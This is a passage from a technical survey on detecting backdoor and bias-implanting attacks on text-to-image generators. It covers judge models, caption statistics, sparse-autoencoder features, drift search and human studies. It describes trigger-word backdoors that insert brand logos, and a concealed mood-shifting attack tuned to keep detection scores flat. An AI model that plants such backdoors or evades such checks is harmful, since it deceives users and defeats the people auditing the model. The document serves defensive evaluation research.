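(The paper prints averages of 88.4% and 86.4% for the first two judges on the attacked model, but its own rows give the values shown here.)

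Before the repair, the judges differed by at most 8 points on any attribute. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because a judge that says yes too readily has few chances to be wrong when nearly every picture has the attribute. After a partial repair, more pictures lack the attribute or have only a trace of it, so differences in specificity start to affect the scores.

That can't explain everything in the table. Two competent judges should not find dark skin in 95.0% and 1.7% of the same pictures. A different question, a fault in sorting the replies or an error in the table seems more likely than a difference in what the models can detect. The figures for red glasses are odd too, because Qwen and Gemini found the glasses in fewer than half of the attacked images and in over 80% after the supposed repair.

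The paper's main comparison still holds despite this, since all three judges rank the repair methods in the same order by average bias rate, with *AutoDebias* best. But the ranking can change for a single attribute. On race, Qwen reports 95.0% for UCE and 6.7% for *AutoDebias*, while Gemini reports 1.7% and 43.3%, so which method does better depends on the judge. The paper also compares the judges with human evaluators, but only by average rate over the 17 attributes, where errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

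### Order, wording and mood

Judges that compare two candidates often favour one position. *Flex-Judge* (2025) reports that its own judge models chose the first of two answers more often than people did, and that people declared ties more often. The usual remedies are to randomise the order, which *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists, or to swap the positions.

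An invented example shows how these remedies differ. Suppose a judge has a real preference in 60 pairs out of 100 and picks the first picture in the other 40. If the attack has no effect and the attacked picture always comes first, the judge will choose it in 30 + 40 = 70 pairs, falsely suggesting an effect. Random order reduces this to 30 + 20 = 50. Now suppose the attack works, and the judge chooses the attacked picture in 54 of the 60 pairs where it has a preference. Random order gives 54 + 20 = 74%, which understates the effect. Showing every pair in both orders identifies the 40 pairs where the judge's choice changes with the order. Treating those as ties leaves 54 out of 60, or 90%.

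The two answers in *Flex-Judge* were texts about an image, so the size of the order effect may well differ for pairs of images. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) notes that most research on judge bias covers only text, and that some multimodal studies cover only narrow areas such as charts. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) calls the use of judge models on generated images a fairly open area, and criticises earlier collections of image pairs for having at most one rating per pair. Without repeated ratings, nobody can tell a judge's error from an ordinary difference of opinion.

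Judges may also rely too little on the picture. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) describes an "informativeness bias" in judges that compare written answers about an image, and counters it by making them check the answers against the image. A judge that receives the prompt along with a generated picture could similarly base its answer on the prompt, so leaving the prompt out is safer unless the question requires it.

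Wording matters most when the concept has no clear boundary. Naseh and colleagues asked LLaVA "Do you see a top hat?", which people will rarely disagree about, but also "Does the person look old?", which has no obvious cutoff. The clean model's rate of 43.9% on the age question depends on how old a person must look before LLaVA answers yes, and a question about people over 70 would probably have given a much lower figure. The published comparison of LLaVA's answers with human judgments covers race and top hats, so the accuracy of its answers about age is unknown.

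Mood is even harder to measure. The sad student appears among Naseh and colleagues' examples, but not among the six attacks for which they report bias rates. All 17 attributes in *AutoDebias* are visible features such as a moustache or a bow tie. Naseh and colleagues measured even the attack they classify as political propaganda with two questions, one about baldness and one about a red tie. Correct answers from LLaVA to both would not show whether viewers would connect the picture with any party.

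The correction for detector error doesn't help here, because it needs a true answer for each labelled image. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree on that answer or have a rule for settling disputes. If five people split three to two on whether a student looks sad, the majority's answer can serve as the label, but disagreeing with it is weak evidence that the judge is wrong. An evaluator should measure how well people agree about a mood before using their labels to grade a judge.

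### Someone has to name the concept

All these detectors need a concept to look for. In *AutoDebias* and the study by Naseh and colleagues, the researchers knew what to ask about because they had planted the attributes. A defender usually doesn't know what to ask. In the final version of their work, *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models*, Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2025) stress how hard it is to detect biased images without knowing the bias in advance.

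Testing for many concepts soon becomes unwieldy. With 200 plausible pairs of trigger words and 50 attributes, an evaluator would make 10,000 comparisons between the clean and attacked models. At the usual 5% significance level, about 500 would produce false alarms even if nobody had attacked the model. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but each comparison then needs more images to detect a modest shift.

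The list may also leave out the one attribute that matters, or describe it at the wrong level of detail. An evaluator who asks about hats in general could miss a switch from caps to top hats, because the share of people wearing hats might stay the same. For an attack like the one by Huang and colleagues, there may be no single object or attribute to list.

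## Finding which concepts moved when none was named

If nobody knows in advance what an attack changed, the evaluator needs a method that suggests candidate concepts. Some researchers describe the images in words and count them. Others split embeddings into thousands of features, or search for prompts on which two models' outputs differ. Little of this work concerns attacks, although one early study tested its measures on planted backdoors.

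### Counting the words in captions

In *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), Vice, Akhtar and colleagues used the captioning network BLIP to describe each generated image. They merged synonyms, dropped irrelevant words and calculated two measures from the remaining words.

Distribution bias depends on how evenly the captions use their words. If word i appears nᵢ times, Vice and colleagues sort the counts, rescale them to run from 0 to 1, and take the area under the curve:

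ñᵢ = (nᵢ − min) / (max − min)

B = Σ (ñᵢ + ñᵢ₊₁) / 2

A small area means a few words dominate, which is interpreted as more bias. Suppose four words appear 101, 51, 26 and 1 times. The rescaled counts are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and the area is 1.25. If an attack raises the first count to 201, the area falls to about 0.88. But if it raises the second count to 101 instead, the area grows to 1.75 and the model looks less biased.

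Jaccard hallucination compares the objects in the prompt, X, with those in the caption, Y:

H = average of 1 − |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

If the prompt is for an apple and the caption mentions an apple and a tree, H is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. A third measure, the generative miss rate, is the share of images that CLIP does not classify as matching the prompt.

Vice and colleagues planted backdoors in four generators to make pictures of burgers, coffee and soft drinks show McDonald's, Starbucks and Coca-Cola branding. A milder version of each attack needed a trigger word, while an extreme version could add the branding without one. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

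| Prompts | Attack | Distribution bias (area) | Jaccard hallucination | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the targets | None | 12.13 | 0.726 | 1.1% |
| About the targets | With trigger | 4.27 | 0.847 | 8.1% |
| About the targets | Extreme | 3.73 | 0.912 | 24.2% |
| General | None | 7.12 | 0.656 | 1.6% |
| General | With trigger | 7.76 | 0.713 | 5.1% |
| General | Extreme | 7.10 | 0.787 | 29.2% |

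On prompts about the targets, all three measures changed in the expected direction for every generator. On general prompts, only 2.4% of which contained a trigger, distribution bias showed no trend. For DeepFloyd-IF, the extreme attack raised the area from 6.67 to 14.93, so the most heavily attacked version appeared the least biased. Vice and colleagues suggest that the versions are biased in different directions, since the clean models already draw mostly men. As in the four-word example, an attack that adds a less common word can flatten the curve.

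The other two measures rose as the attack got stronger, even on general prompts. But Jaccard hallucination is about 0.65 without any attack, because pictures nearly always contain things the prompt didn't mention. Also, if an attack only makes a student look gloomier, the caption may stay the same.

The word counts are more informative than the measures that summarise them. With the milder attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5, captions for general prompts used "cup" 192 more times than with the clean model and "green" 183 more times, which could lead an evaluator to suspect Starbucks. But "sitting", which has no obvious connection with any planted brand, rose by 109, more than "red" (71), which is a colour of two of the brands. A null baseline would show which of these changes could be noise.

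In *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) applied the same measures to 103 public models. They removed common colour words from the captions because these skewed the results. This may be sensible for ranking models, but in the earlier test it would have excluded both "green" and "red". They also combined the measures into a single score, −[ln B + ln(1 − H) + ln(1 − miss rate)], which can't show which concept changed.

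### Suggestions from captions and from pictures

OpenBias (D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to read a set of captions and propose biases the generated images might have. A question-answering model then checks the images for each proposed bias. Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models*, point out that the proposals come from the captions, not the images. For example, a language model given the caption "Einstein writing a letter" is unlikely to propose top hats, even if the images contain them.

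Developers of competing methods report several such gaps. *MineTheGap* (2025) tested OpenBias on 200 prompts that its own method had selected as biased, and OpenBias proposed only 19 distinct biases. For "A hedgehog nestled in a handwoven rattan basket", it proposed the animal and the basket's material as biases, then discarded both because the caption already specified them. *AutoDebias* reports a detection accuracy of 31.1% for OpenBias and 91.6% for its own method, and notes that OpenBias wasn't designed for details such as spiky hair.

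Dunlap and colleagues' own method, CompCon, starts from the pictures and compares two models. For each of 50 prompts, GPT-4o receives a grid with one model's images in the top row and the other's in the bottom row, and lists attributes that are more common in one row. CLIP then checks each attribute on all the prompts. If s is the cosine similarity between the attribute a and an image, a prompt counts as diverging when

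s(a, first model's image) > t and s(a, first image) − s(a, second image) > δ

The attribute's score is the share of prompts that diverge. For this stage Dunlap and colleagues set t to 0 and δ to 0.05.

CompCon next looks for the kind of prompt that produces the attribute. GPT-4o compares 25 diverging prompts with 25 others, describes how the diverging ones differ, and writes 25 new prompts that fit the description without mentioning the attribute. Both models generate images from the new prompts, CLIP sorts them, and the cycle repeats. In a comparison of the generators PixArt and SDXL-Lightning, the share of new prompts that produced wet streets only in PixArt rose from 8% in the first round to 52% in the last. The final description referred to bleakness and negative emotion in an urban setting.

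That is close to what an evaluator would want for a change of mood, because it gives both a visible sign and the prompts that produce it. The 52% may be slightly too high, since CompCon keeps the round with the highest share and each round has only 25 prompts. New prompts would give a fairer estimate.

Dunlap and colleagues tested CompCon on 60 known differences, which they created by running one model on each prompt with and without a mention of an attribute such as neon colours. This resembles an attack that secretly adds a phrase to the prompt. CompCon's first guess at the attribute scored 0.60 on average, where 1 is a full match and 0.5 a partial one. A method that compares captions scored 0.47, which they attribute to the captions lacking detail. They also checked for false positives, but with only five randomly chosen attributes on ten of the differences. The highest score was 1%, compared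 with 15% for real attributes.

Many of CompCon's mistakes come from CLIP. For example, CLIP detected a difference in formal attire when both images showed it, and in glowing red eyes when neither did. A δ of 0.05 is a big gap on CLIP's scale, so a slightly sadder face could easily fall below that threshold. The results also depend heavily on the starting prompts. If none of them contains a backdoor's trigger, the search has no example of the backdoor's effect to start from.

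### Splitting embeddings into features

A sparse autoencoder avoids the need for captions by expressing an embedding as a combination of a few features, many of them interpretable. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) trained one with 32,000 features to find what image generators produce too often or too rarely. They used the captions of 10,000 web images to generate a counterpart to each image.

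DINOv2, a later version of DINO, turns each image into an embedding a. The autoencoder then computes an activation z for every feature. The activations are never negative and nearly all are zero. Each feature also has a vector d, and the weighted sum of these vectors approximates the original embedding:

a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂₀₀₀d₃₂₀₀₀

Training makes the approximation as close as possible while allowing only a few active features per image. Ordinary sparse autoencoders can learn quite different features when trained with different seeds. To reduce this variation, Bohacek and colleagues used a variant in which every d is a weighted average of training embeddings.

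For each feature k, they average the activations in each set of images, subtract, and apply the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

score(k) = σ(average zₖ over generated images − average zₖ over real images)

σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

If the averages are equal, the score is σ(0) = 0.5, meaning no change. If a feature averages 2.0 in generated images and 1.2 in real ones, its score is σ(0.8), or about 0.69. Bohacek and colleagues call a feature suppressed below 0.1 and exaggerated above 0.9, which requires a difference of about 2.2 in either direction. (They also write the score as a ratio of probabilities, but with their definitions that ratio has the opposite sign.)

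In four generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, the method found suppressed features such as bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents, and exaggerated features such as palm trees and wooden backgrounds. Its main attraction is that nobody has to name these features beforehand.

The score is not a probability, and its cut-offs mean something different for an autoencoder with larger or smaller activations. Because it uses an average over prompts, it can also understate an attack that affects only a few of them. If an attack raises a feature by 3 on 1% of prompts, the average difference is 0.03 and the score is 0.507, compared with 0.95 on the affected prompts alone.

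### Flat FID and damaged concepts

In *DriftScope* (July 2026), Laria and colleagues adapted this method to compare two versions of one model. They studied unlearning, which removes a concept, and customisation, which adds one, but not attacks.

They ran 10,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts, through the original and altered models with matched seeds. They then calculated the same score, using the original model's images in place of real ones. As a null baseline, they generated two sets of images from one unmodified model with different seeds. The baseline scores were all close to 0.5, while most altered models had many features with scores near 0 or 1. Models customised on a dog also had many such features, and one of the customisation methods used only five photographs. So extreme scores can show that someone has altered a model, but they are not evidence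 of an attack.

Laria and colleagues tested whether the altered models had lost abilities by using the models' images to classify real photographs. For each class, they generated 240 images and averaged their CLIP embeddings, then assigned each photograph to the class with the nearest average. If a model draws cats badly, its average for cats moves and more photographs of cats get the wrong label.

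The unlearning method SPM removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with little effect on the usual scores. The FID between the original and altered models' images was only 3.6, and KID was 0.00002. But accuracy on one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, fell by 18.9 points. Another method, EraseDiff, produced an FID of 321.6 and a worst-class drop of 91.9 points. FID therefore revealed that EraseDiff had ruined the model, but it did not reveal the local damage in the still usable SPM model.

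A class can also lose photographs when the average of a neighbouring class moves towards it, so the 18.9-point fall doesn't prove that the model draws that class worse. The fall is also the largest of ten changes, and Laria and colleagues don't report how far the worst class would fall between two seeds of the unmodified model.

Laria and colleagues' evidence for customisation is less clear. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 models customised with DreamBooth, which fine-tunes on a handful of photographs, accuracy on flowers changed by −2.9 points with a standard deviation of 12.2. They infer that most kinds of flower were unaffected and some were badly damaged. But the standard deviation measures variation between models customised on ten different concepts, not between kinds of flower. The 64-point drop for one flower in their 2024 study is better evidence.

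### Searching for words on which two models disagree

Laria and colleagues then built a tool, also called DriftScope, that searches for the prompts most affected by an alteration. It uses the denoiser's cross-attention, which produces a map for each token in a prompt showing how strongly that token influences each position in the picture.

The search begins with a template such as "A photo of a ___". A language model trained to fill gaps chooses the missing word, and a set of adjustable numbers placed before the template influences its choice. The original and altered models then process the finished prompt from the same seeds. If A(M, p, s) is the attention map of model M for prompt p and seed s in one layer, the distance between the models is

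D(p) = (1/S) Σₛ Σ_layers ‖A(original, p, s) − A(altered, p, s)‖₁

where S is the number of seeds and ‖…‖₁ adds up the absolute differences at every position and token. The search adjusts the numbers to increase D while leaving both image generators unchanged. Word choices are discrete, so it uses a smooth approximation that lets gradients pass through them.

To save time, Laria and colleagues ran only the first four denoising steps, which largely determine what a picture contains. They made 100 runs for each of five templates and kept the five words that came up most often. They also reversed the search to find words for which the attention maps barely differed. They then generated 100 images per word with each model and measured the CLIP similarity of each pair. In the table, SPM, ESD and Scissorhands are unlearning methods, and each row averages over six altered concepts.

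| Method | Model | High-drift words | Low-drift words | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| ESD | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Scissorhands | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| DreamBooth | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| DreamBooth | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| DreamBooth | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.00 |

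The search worked clearly for SPM. Image pairs for low-drift words were nearly identical, with an average LPIPS distance of 0.14, compared with 0.33 for high-drift words. After SPM unlearned nudity, the high-drift words were "body", "woman", "baby", "goddess" and "sheet". After it unlearned churches, they included "church", "sermon" and "priest".

The separation was modest for ESD. The gap in CLIP similarity was almost as large as for SPM, but LPIPS differed only slightly, at 0.57 and 0.52. Even low-drift words produced quite different pictures. Laria and colleagues suspect that ESD causes broader damage that leaves few words untouched. Its high-drift words are also hard to interpret. When ESD unlearned churches, they were "wolf", "russian", "reporter", "future" and "beach".

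Stable Diffusion 3.5 showed no separation in CLIP similarity, and the word lists suggest why. For a model customised on a car, the high-drift words were "girl", "woman", "man", "child" and "boy", and the low-drift words were "girl", "man", "boy", "baby" and "woman". The lists share four of their five words, and neither includes "car". Laria and colleagues choose words by how often they come up across runs, so words that the language model already favours may be chosen whether the search raises or lowers D. Random words would have been a useful control.

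Laria and colleagues tested DriftScope only on customisation and unlearning, so its usefulness against attacks is an inference. It might find a backdoor triggered by a common word, but a Cyrillic look-alike letter would be harder to find because the language model may never choose it. If the trigger is a pair of words, such as "president" and "writing", either word alone may have little effect, so finding one would not guide the search towards the other. DriftScope also returns words from prompts rather than descriptions of how the images changed. An evaluator who learned that "student" had drifted would still have to compare the images, perhaps with CompCon's image grids, to discover that the students looked sadder.

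### False discoveries among thousands of features

Testing 32,000 features at the 5% level produces about 1,600 false alarms, even more than testing a long list of named concepts. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each feature would need a p-value below 0.05/32,000, or about 0.0000016. Raj, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) used this correction in *BiasDora* when searching for stereotypes in generated images. They had a model describe pictures of people from about 400 groups, then looked for words that occurred unusually often with one group. A threshold this strict can hide modest changes, which label-free manipulations may cause in large numbers.

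The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the features it reports. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one for which

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ i × q / m

then reports that feature and all those before it. With q = 10%, a list of 100 features needs p-values of at most about 0.0003, and on average no more than about ten should be false. That is acceptable if someone will check each feature afterwards.

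Paired generation allows another test, which accounts for features that often occur together. The evaluator randomly swaps the clean and attacked images within pairs, recalculates every difference relative to its standard error, and records the largest. After 1,000 repetitions, an observed difference larger than 95% of these maxima is unlikely to be due to chance. If there are several seeds per prompt, the evaluator should swap all the pairs for a prompt together, because they aren't independent.

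None of these tests rules out harmless fine-tuning as the cause of a shift, so the evaluator should also look for features that moved much further in the attacked model than in harmlessly fine-tuned copies. The evaluator should then check those features on new prompts, because the largest of 32,000 differences will usually be smaller when measured again.

### Features that resist naming

People name a feature by looking at the images in which it is most active. This works well when the images all show palm trees, for example, but some features are too specific or mix several things. A mood could also be split among features for muted colours, wet streets and slumped shoulders, none of which moves far enough to stand out. Bohacek and colleagues also warn that their method misses any concept that DINOv2 or the autoencoder represents poorly.

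When evaluating an attack, it would help to look at the pairs in which a feature rose most, as well as the images where it is strongest overall. If the attacked picture in each of those pairs has a darker sky, "dark sky" is a reasonable guess at what the feature represents. The evaluator can then treat "dark sky" as a named concept and measure its bias rate on fresh images. A feature that nobody can name may still be evidence that the model changed, but the evaluator can't use it to tell what the pictures now convey.

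### When there is no clean copy

DriftScope was designed to compare two versions of the same architecture, so it needs a related model and access to both models' weights. An evaluator without a clean copy might compare the suspect model with an unrelated one, but generators differ widely. Stable Diffusion 1.5's feature scores correlated at 0.82 with those of version 2.1, but at only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's.

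Dunlap and colleagues suggest extending CompCon to find attributes that appear in one model but in none of several others. This would remove some false leads. For prompts about strong emotions, PixArt draws flames and SDXL-Lightning doesn't, but Playground draws them too, so adding Playground to the comparison would rule them out. An attribute unique to one model may still have an innocent cause. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that PixArt and Playground resemble each other because their developers both chose highly aesthetic training images. A developer with more unusual taste could produce a model with attributes that none of the others have.

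## Human judgement, and the other measures checked against it

A person can see that a picture is gloomy, whether the gloom is in a face or in the sky, without a detector or a list of features. This makes human judgement the natural check on the other measures. The check still depends on asking viewers the right question, because they may notice a change without finding it suspicious, or respond to a change they would never have pointed out.

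### Three questions for viewers

An evaluator can ask whether people see any difference between a clean picture and its attacked partner. The test should include some pairs of identical pictures, because people sometimes report differences that aren't there. If H is the share of real pairs that people call different and F the share of identical pairs, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.69) is about 0.5. Someone who calls 69% of real pairs and 31% of identical pairs different gets a d′ of about 1. Someone who calls 90% of both different gets 0.

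The evaluator can also ask which picture conveys more of a stated quality, such as sadness. Neither answer shows whether seeing the pictures changes what viewers believe. To test that, the evaluator has to show different pictures to different people and then ask them about something else.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) show that a change can sway people's choices even when it looks like harmless noise. They altered photographs by at most 2 to 16 brightness levels out of 255, in a way that pushed neural networks towards a wrong label such as "cat". People saw two altered versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked and had to choose the more cat-like one. In one experiment, the second version contained the same alteration flipped left to right, which kept the amount of change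 but broke its match with the picture. People were slightly more likely than chance to choose the version that pushed the networks towards the label. The 95% interval for this bias was 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5 to 7 in two others, each with about 390 people.

### Designing the comparison

*Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) surveys 37 papers. Many relied only on automatic measures such as FID, or described their human evaluations too poorly for anyone to repeat them, so the paper proposes a standard protocol for human evaluation.

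The wording of the question matters most. *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) asked raters to compare pictures by "personal preference" and suggested image quality, match with the prompt and aesthetics as criteria. Raters practised on 30 pairs to settle on a standard, then compared 400. The practice round is sensible, but a question about preference could easily miss a change of mood. At ten seconds a pair, 400 comparisons would take more than an hour, so tiredness could affect the later answers.

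In a forced choice, people must pick one of two pictures. This brings out weak tendencies, like the one Veerabadran and colleagues measured, that might disappear if everyone could answer "not sure". But people also have to answer when neither option fits. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that people's apparent agreement with neural networks about distorted images came partly from guessing based on colours and the few labels on offer. Agreement fell to near chance when those factors were controlled. Similarly, people asked to choose the sadder of two pictures must pick one even if both look equally sad. A "not sure" option avoids this, but some people use it much more readily than others.

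Blinding means raters don't know which picture comes from the attacked model. The evaluator should also randomise which picture appears on the left and ask any question about suspicion before naming the quality being measured.

Agreement between raters shows whether they are judging the same thing. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement pₒ with the agreement pₑ expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

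Suppose two raters each choose the attacked picture in 80% of pairs and agree on 74% of pairs. Chance alone would give 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, so κ is only 0.19. Averaging over more raters helps. If the ratings of any two people correlate at r, the average of k ratings has a reliability of

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

If the correlation between raters is r = 0.2, the reliability of their mean rating is 0.43 with three raters and 0.83 with 20. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) collected about 20 ratings for each of 1,374 faces.

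Smaller effects require more choices to detect. If people choose the attacked picture 70% of the time instead of 50%, an evaluator needs about 47 independent choices for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they choose it 55% of the time, the evaluator needs about 780.

### An attack tested with nearly every measure

Huang and colleagues evaluated their implicit-bias attack using a judge model, human evaluators and most of the usual scores. The attack shifts each prompt's vectors in a direction such as negative mood, and adjusts that direction to suit the prompt.

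The main test used 1,000 captions describing people from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, to make matched pairs of images with Stable Diffusion 2.1. The judge, LLaVA 1.6, first described the differences between the two images, then classified the right-hand one as more negative, more positive or similar in mood. The test compared the full attack with two simpler methods. One added negative words to the prompt, and the other added the same direction to every prompt without adjustment. PickScore, in the last row, is a score trained on people's preferences.

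| Measure | No attack | Negative words | Fixed direction | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: more negative | 14.4% | 89.1% | 82.2% | 80.2% |
| Judge: more positive | 6.7% | 6.9% | 12.5% | 12.8% |
| Judge: similar | 78.9% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| CLIP, image and prompt | 0.363 | 0.346 | 0.360 | 0.364 |
| CLIP, image and clean image | 1.000 | 0.735 | 0.814 | 0.879 |
| SSIM | 1.000 | 0.522 | 0.588 | 0.699 |
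| FID | 39.3 | 40.1 | 39.2 | 39.1 |
| PickScore | 21.8 | 21.4 | 21.6 | 21.8 |

A version that added a positive mood worked about as well, with 83.7% of its pictures judged more positive. The negative module also worked on subjects it had not been trained on, with the judge calling 95.1% of animal pictures and 89.2% of landscapes more negative.

### The judge's false alarms

In the "no attack" column, LLaVA reported a difference in mood for 21.1% of pairs, although CLIP similarity and SSIM were both exactly 1. The paper's main text describes each pair as two normally generated images. But its supplement explains that, in the same test on SDXL, the judge saw the same image twice, so 21.1% is a false alarm rate.

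| Generator | Unattacked: negative | Unattacked: positive | Attacked: negative | Attacked: positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 14.4% | 6.7% | 80.2% | 12.8% |
| SDXL | 1.7% | 46.9% | 35.1% | 33.4% |
| FLUX | 8.0% | 21.2% | 65.4% | 34.4% |
| MUSE | 10.8% | 16.6% | 91.2% | 8.6% |

On SDXL, the false alarm rate was 48.6%. Huang and colleagues attribute the many "more positive" verdicts there to SDXL's tendency to make cheerful pictures, but that tendency can't make a picture more cheerful than an identical copy. More likely, LLaVA sometimes described the mood of the picture instead of comparing the two. If any reported difference in mood counts as calling the pair different, LLaVA's d′ was about 2.3 on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 0.5 on SDXL.

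The attacked picture was also always on the right. On pairs of identical pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, LLaVA rated the right-hand one more negative about twice as often as more positive, a bias that favours the attack. This bias is far too small to explain a rate of 80.2%, but randomising the order would have removed doubt about its effect.

On FLUX, the negative attack raised "more positive" verdicts from 21.2% to 34.4% and cut "similar" verdicts from 70.8% to 0.2%. The attack may have made some pictures more cheerful, or LLaVA may have found a difference in mood whenever the pictures visibly differed. The second explanation fits the fall in "similar" verdicts. It also fits another of the paper's tests, in which SControl, a method meant for explicit attributes, was used to add negativity and got 59.0% negative verdicts, 40.8% positive and 0.2% similar.

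Identical pictures are therefore too easy a baseline. A harmless change of the same size might get "more negative" verdicts nearly half the time, rather than in 14.4% of pairs. A good control would be to add a random direction of equal length to the prompt's vectors, similar to the flipped alterations of Veerabadran and colleagues. Without such a control, subtracting the share of positive verdicts from the share of negative ones at least cancels out random answers. The difference is 67 points for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 83 for MUSE, 31 for FLUX and 18 for SControl. It is only 2 points for SDXL's pictures of people, but the judge's strong bias towards "positive" makes that figure hard to interpret.

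### What 24 people saw

Huang and colleagues also showed 20 pairs to each of 24 people, with the two pictures in random order. Participants first chose the picture more likely to contain an implanted bias, then the one that better reflected a stated bias. They could answer "not sure" to either question.

| Method | Suspicious: attacked | Suspicious: original | Not sure | Negative: attacked | Negative: original | Not sure |
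|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative words | 57.5% | 22.5% | 20.0% | 75.5% | 17.5% | 5.0% |
| Fixed direction | 47.5% | 25.0% | 27.5% | 72.8% | 20.6% | 6.6% |
| Full attack | 35.8% | 35.7% | 28.5% | 67.3% | 8.9% | 23.8% |

(The answers about negativity in the first row add up to only 98%, so one is probably a misprint.)

The 24 people judged 480 pairs in all. Huang and colleagues don't say how these were divided, but an even split would give each method 160 pairs and make the 95% interval for the 67.3% about 60% to 75%. Excluding "not sure" answers, people chose the attacked picture as the more negative one 88% of the time, with an interval of 83% to 94%. The study is small, but it is good evidence that people could see which way the mood had shifted.

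It is much weaker evidence that the attack raised no suspicion. The standard error of the difference between two shares of the same n answers is

√{[p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²] / n}

With shares of 35.8% and 35.7% among 160 answers, the standard error of the difference is 6.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −13 to +13 points. Narrowing it to 5 points either way would take about 1,100 answers.

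Both intervals are somewhat too narrow because they treat every answer as independent. If each person gives m answers and any two of that person's answers have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With about 6.7 answers per person and a correlation of 0.1, the 13 points become about 16.

The ranking of the methods also depends on how "not sure" answers are counted. Adding negative words has the highest raw share of "more negative" choices, at 75.5%. Among people who made a choice, the full attack leads with 88%, followed by negative words with 81% and the fixed direction with 78%. Dividing the "not sure" answers equally puts all three between 76% and 80%.

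Participants evidently saw a difference between the pictures, since they identified one as more negative in 76% of pairs. But they suspected both versions equally and couldn't tell which had been tampered with, which is understandable when both are plausible pictures of the same scene. Ordinary users would probably find it even harder to tell, because they never see the clean version. But someone who sees hundreds of pictures from one service might notice a pattern that isn't visible in any single pair.

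### What each measure detected

The CLIP score correctly showed that the pictures still matched their captions, and it could also detect when a match was lost. When Huang and colleagues tried a debiasing defence that modifies the token marking the end of the prompt, the score fell from 0.364 to 0.139. LLaVA still classified 79.6% of those pictures as more negative, almost the same as without the defence. An evaluator who saw only LLaVA's results would not have known that the defence had stopped the pictures from matching their prompts.

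A flat CLIP score is good evidence that an attack is concealed, but it does not prove that the attack is harmless, because a gloomier picture can still fit its caption. Huang and colleagues tried to keep the pictures faithful to the prompt and close to the originals so that their attack would be hard to detect, and they use CLIP scores and SSIM to show that they succeeded.

The similarity between clean and attacked images detected a change, but it ranked the methods by how much they altered the picture. Negative words moved images more than twice as far as the full attack (0.265 against 0.121, as one minus the cosine), while the judge's rates differed by only 9 points. SSIM gave the same ranking. The full attack's SSIM of 0.70 indicates substantial pixel changes, yet people were no more suspicious of the attacked pictures. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware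 Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, likewise argue that large pixel changes can be hard for people to detect if they preserve the picture's meaning.

FID barely moved, partly because it presumably compared the images with a set of photographs, and gloomy pictures can look as realistic as cheerful ones. The reference can't have been the unattacked images themselves, because they scored 39.3 rather than 0. PickScore also barely changed, which suggests that people would like the attacked pictures about as much as the unattacked ones.

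The judge came closest to the human answers. Leaving out ties, it called the attacked picture more negative in 86% of pairs, while people did so in 88%. For the two simpler methods, the judge's share was 9 to 12 percentage points higher than people's. But only the totals can be compared, and equal totals can hide disagreement about individual pictures, as they did for the top hats of Naseh and colleagues.

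Beauty ratings show how an automated score can get a trend wrong. Alvero and colleagues compared faces from 27 generators with photographs of real people. Their three automated attractiveness scores correlated with human ratings at 0.48 to 0.61. From version 6 to version 8 of Midjourney, the average automated gap between generated and real faces shrank from 0.88 to 0.36 standard deviations, which alone would suggest that the bias was fading. But the gap in human ratings grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points on a seven-point scale.

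### Effects on what viewers believe

Huang and colleagues warn that biased images may gradually influence users, but they didn't test this. Three other studies measured how generated images affect viewers, but they used images that no attacker had altered.

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, showed people six images and then asked them to estimate, for example, what percentage of chefs in the United States are White. Some people saw six White chefs and others saw six chefs of different races. Another 135 people answered without seeing any images. The other experiments covered the share of men in a profession, beards among Middle Eastern men and head coverings among Middle Eastern women.

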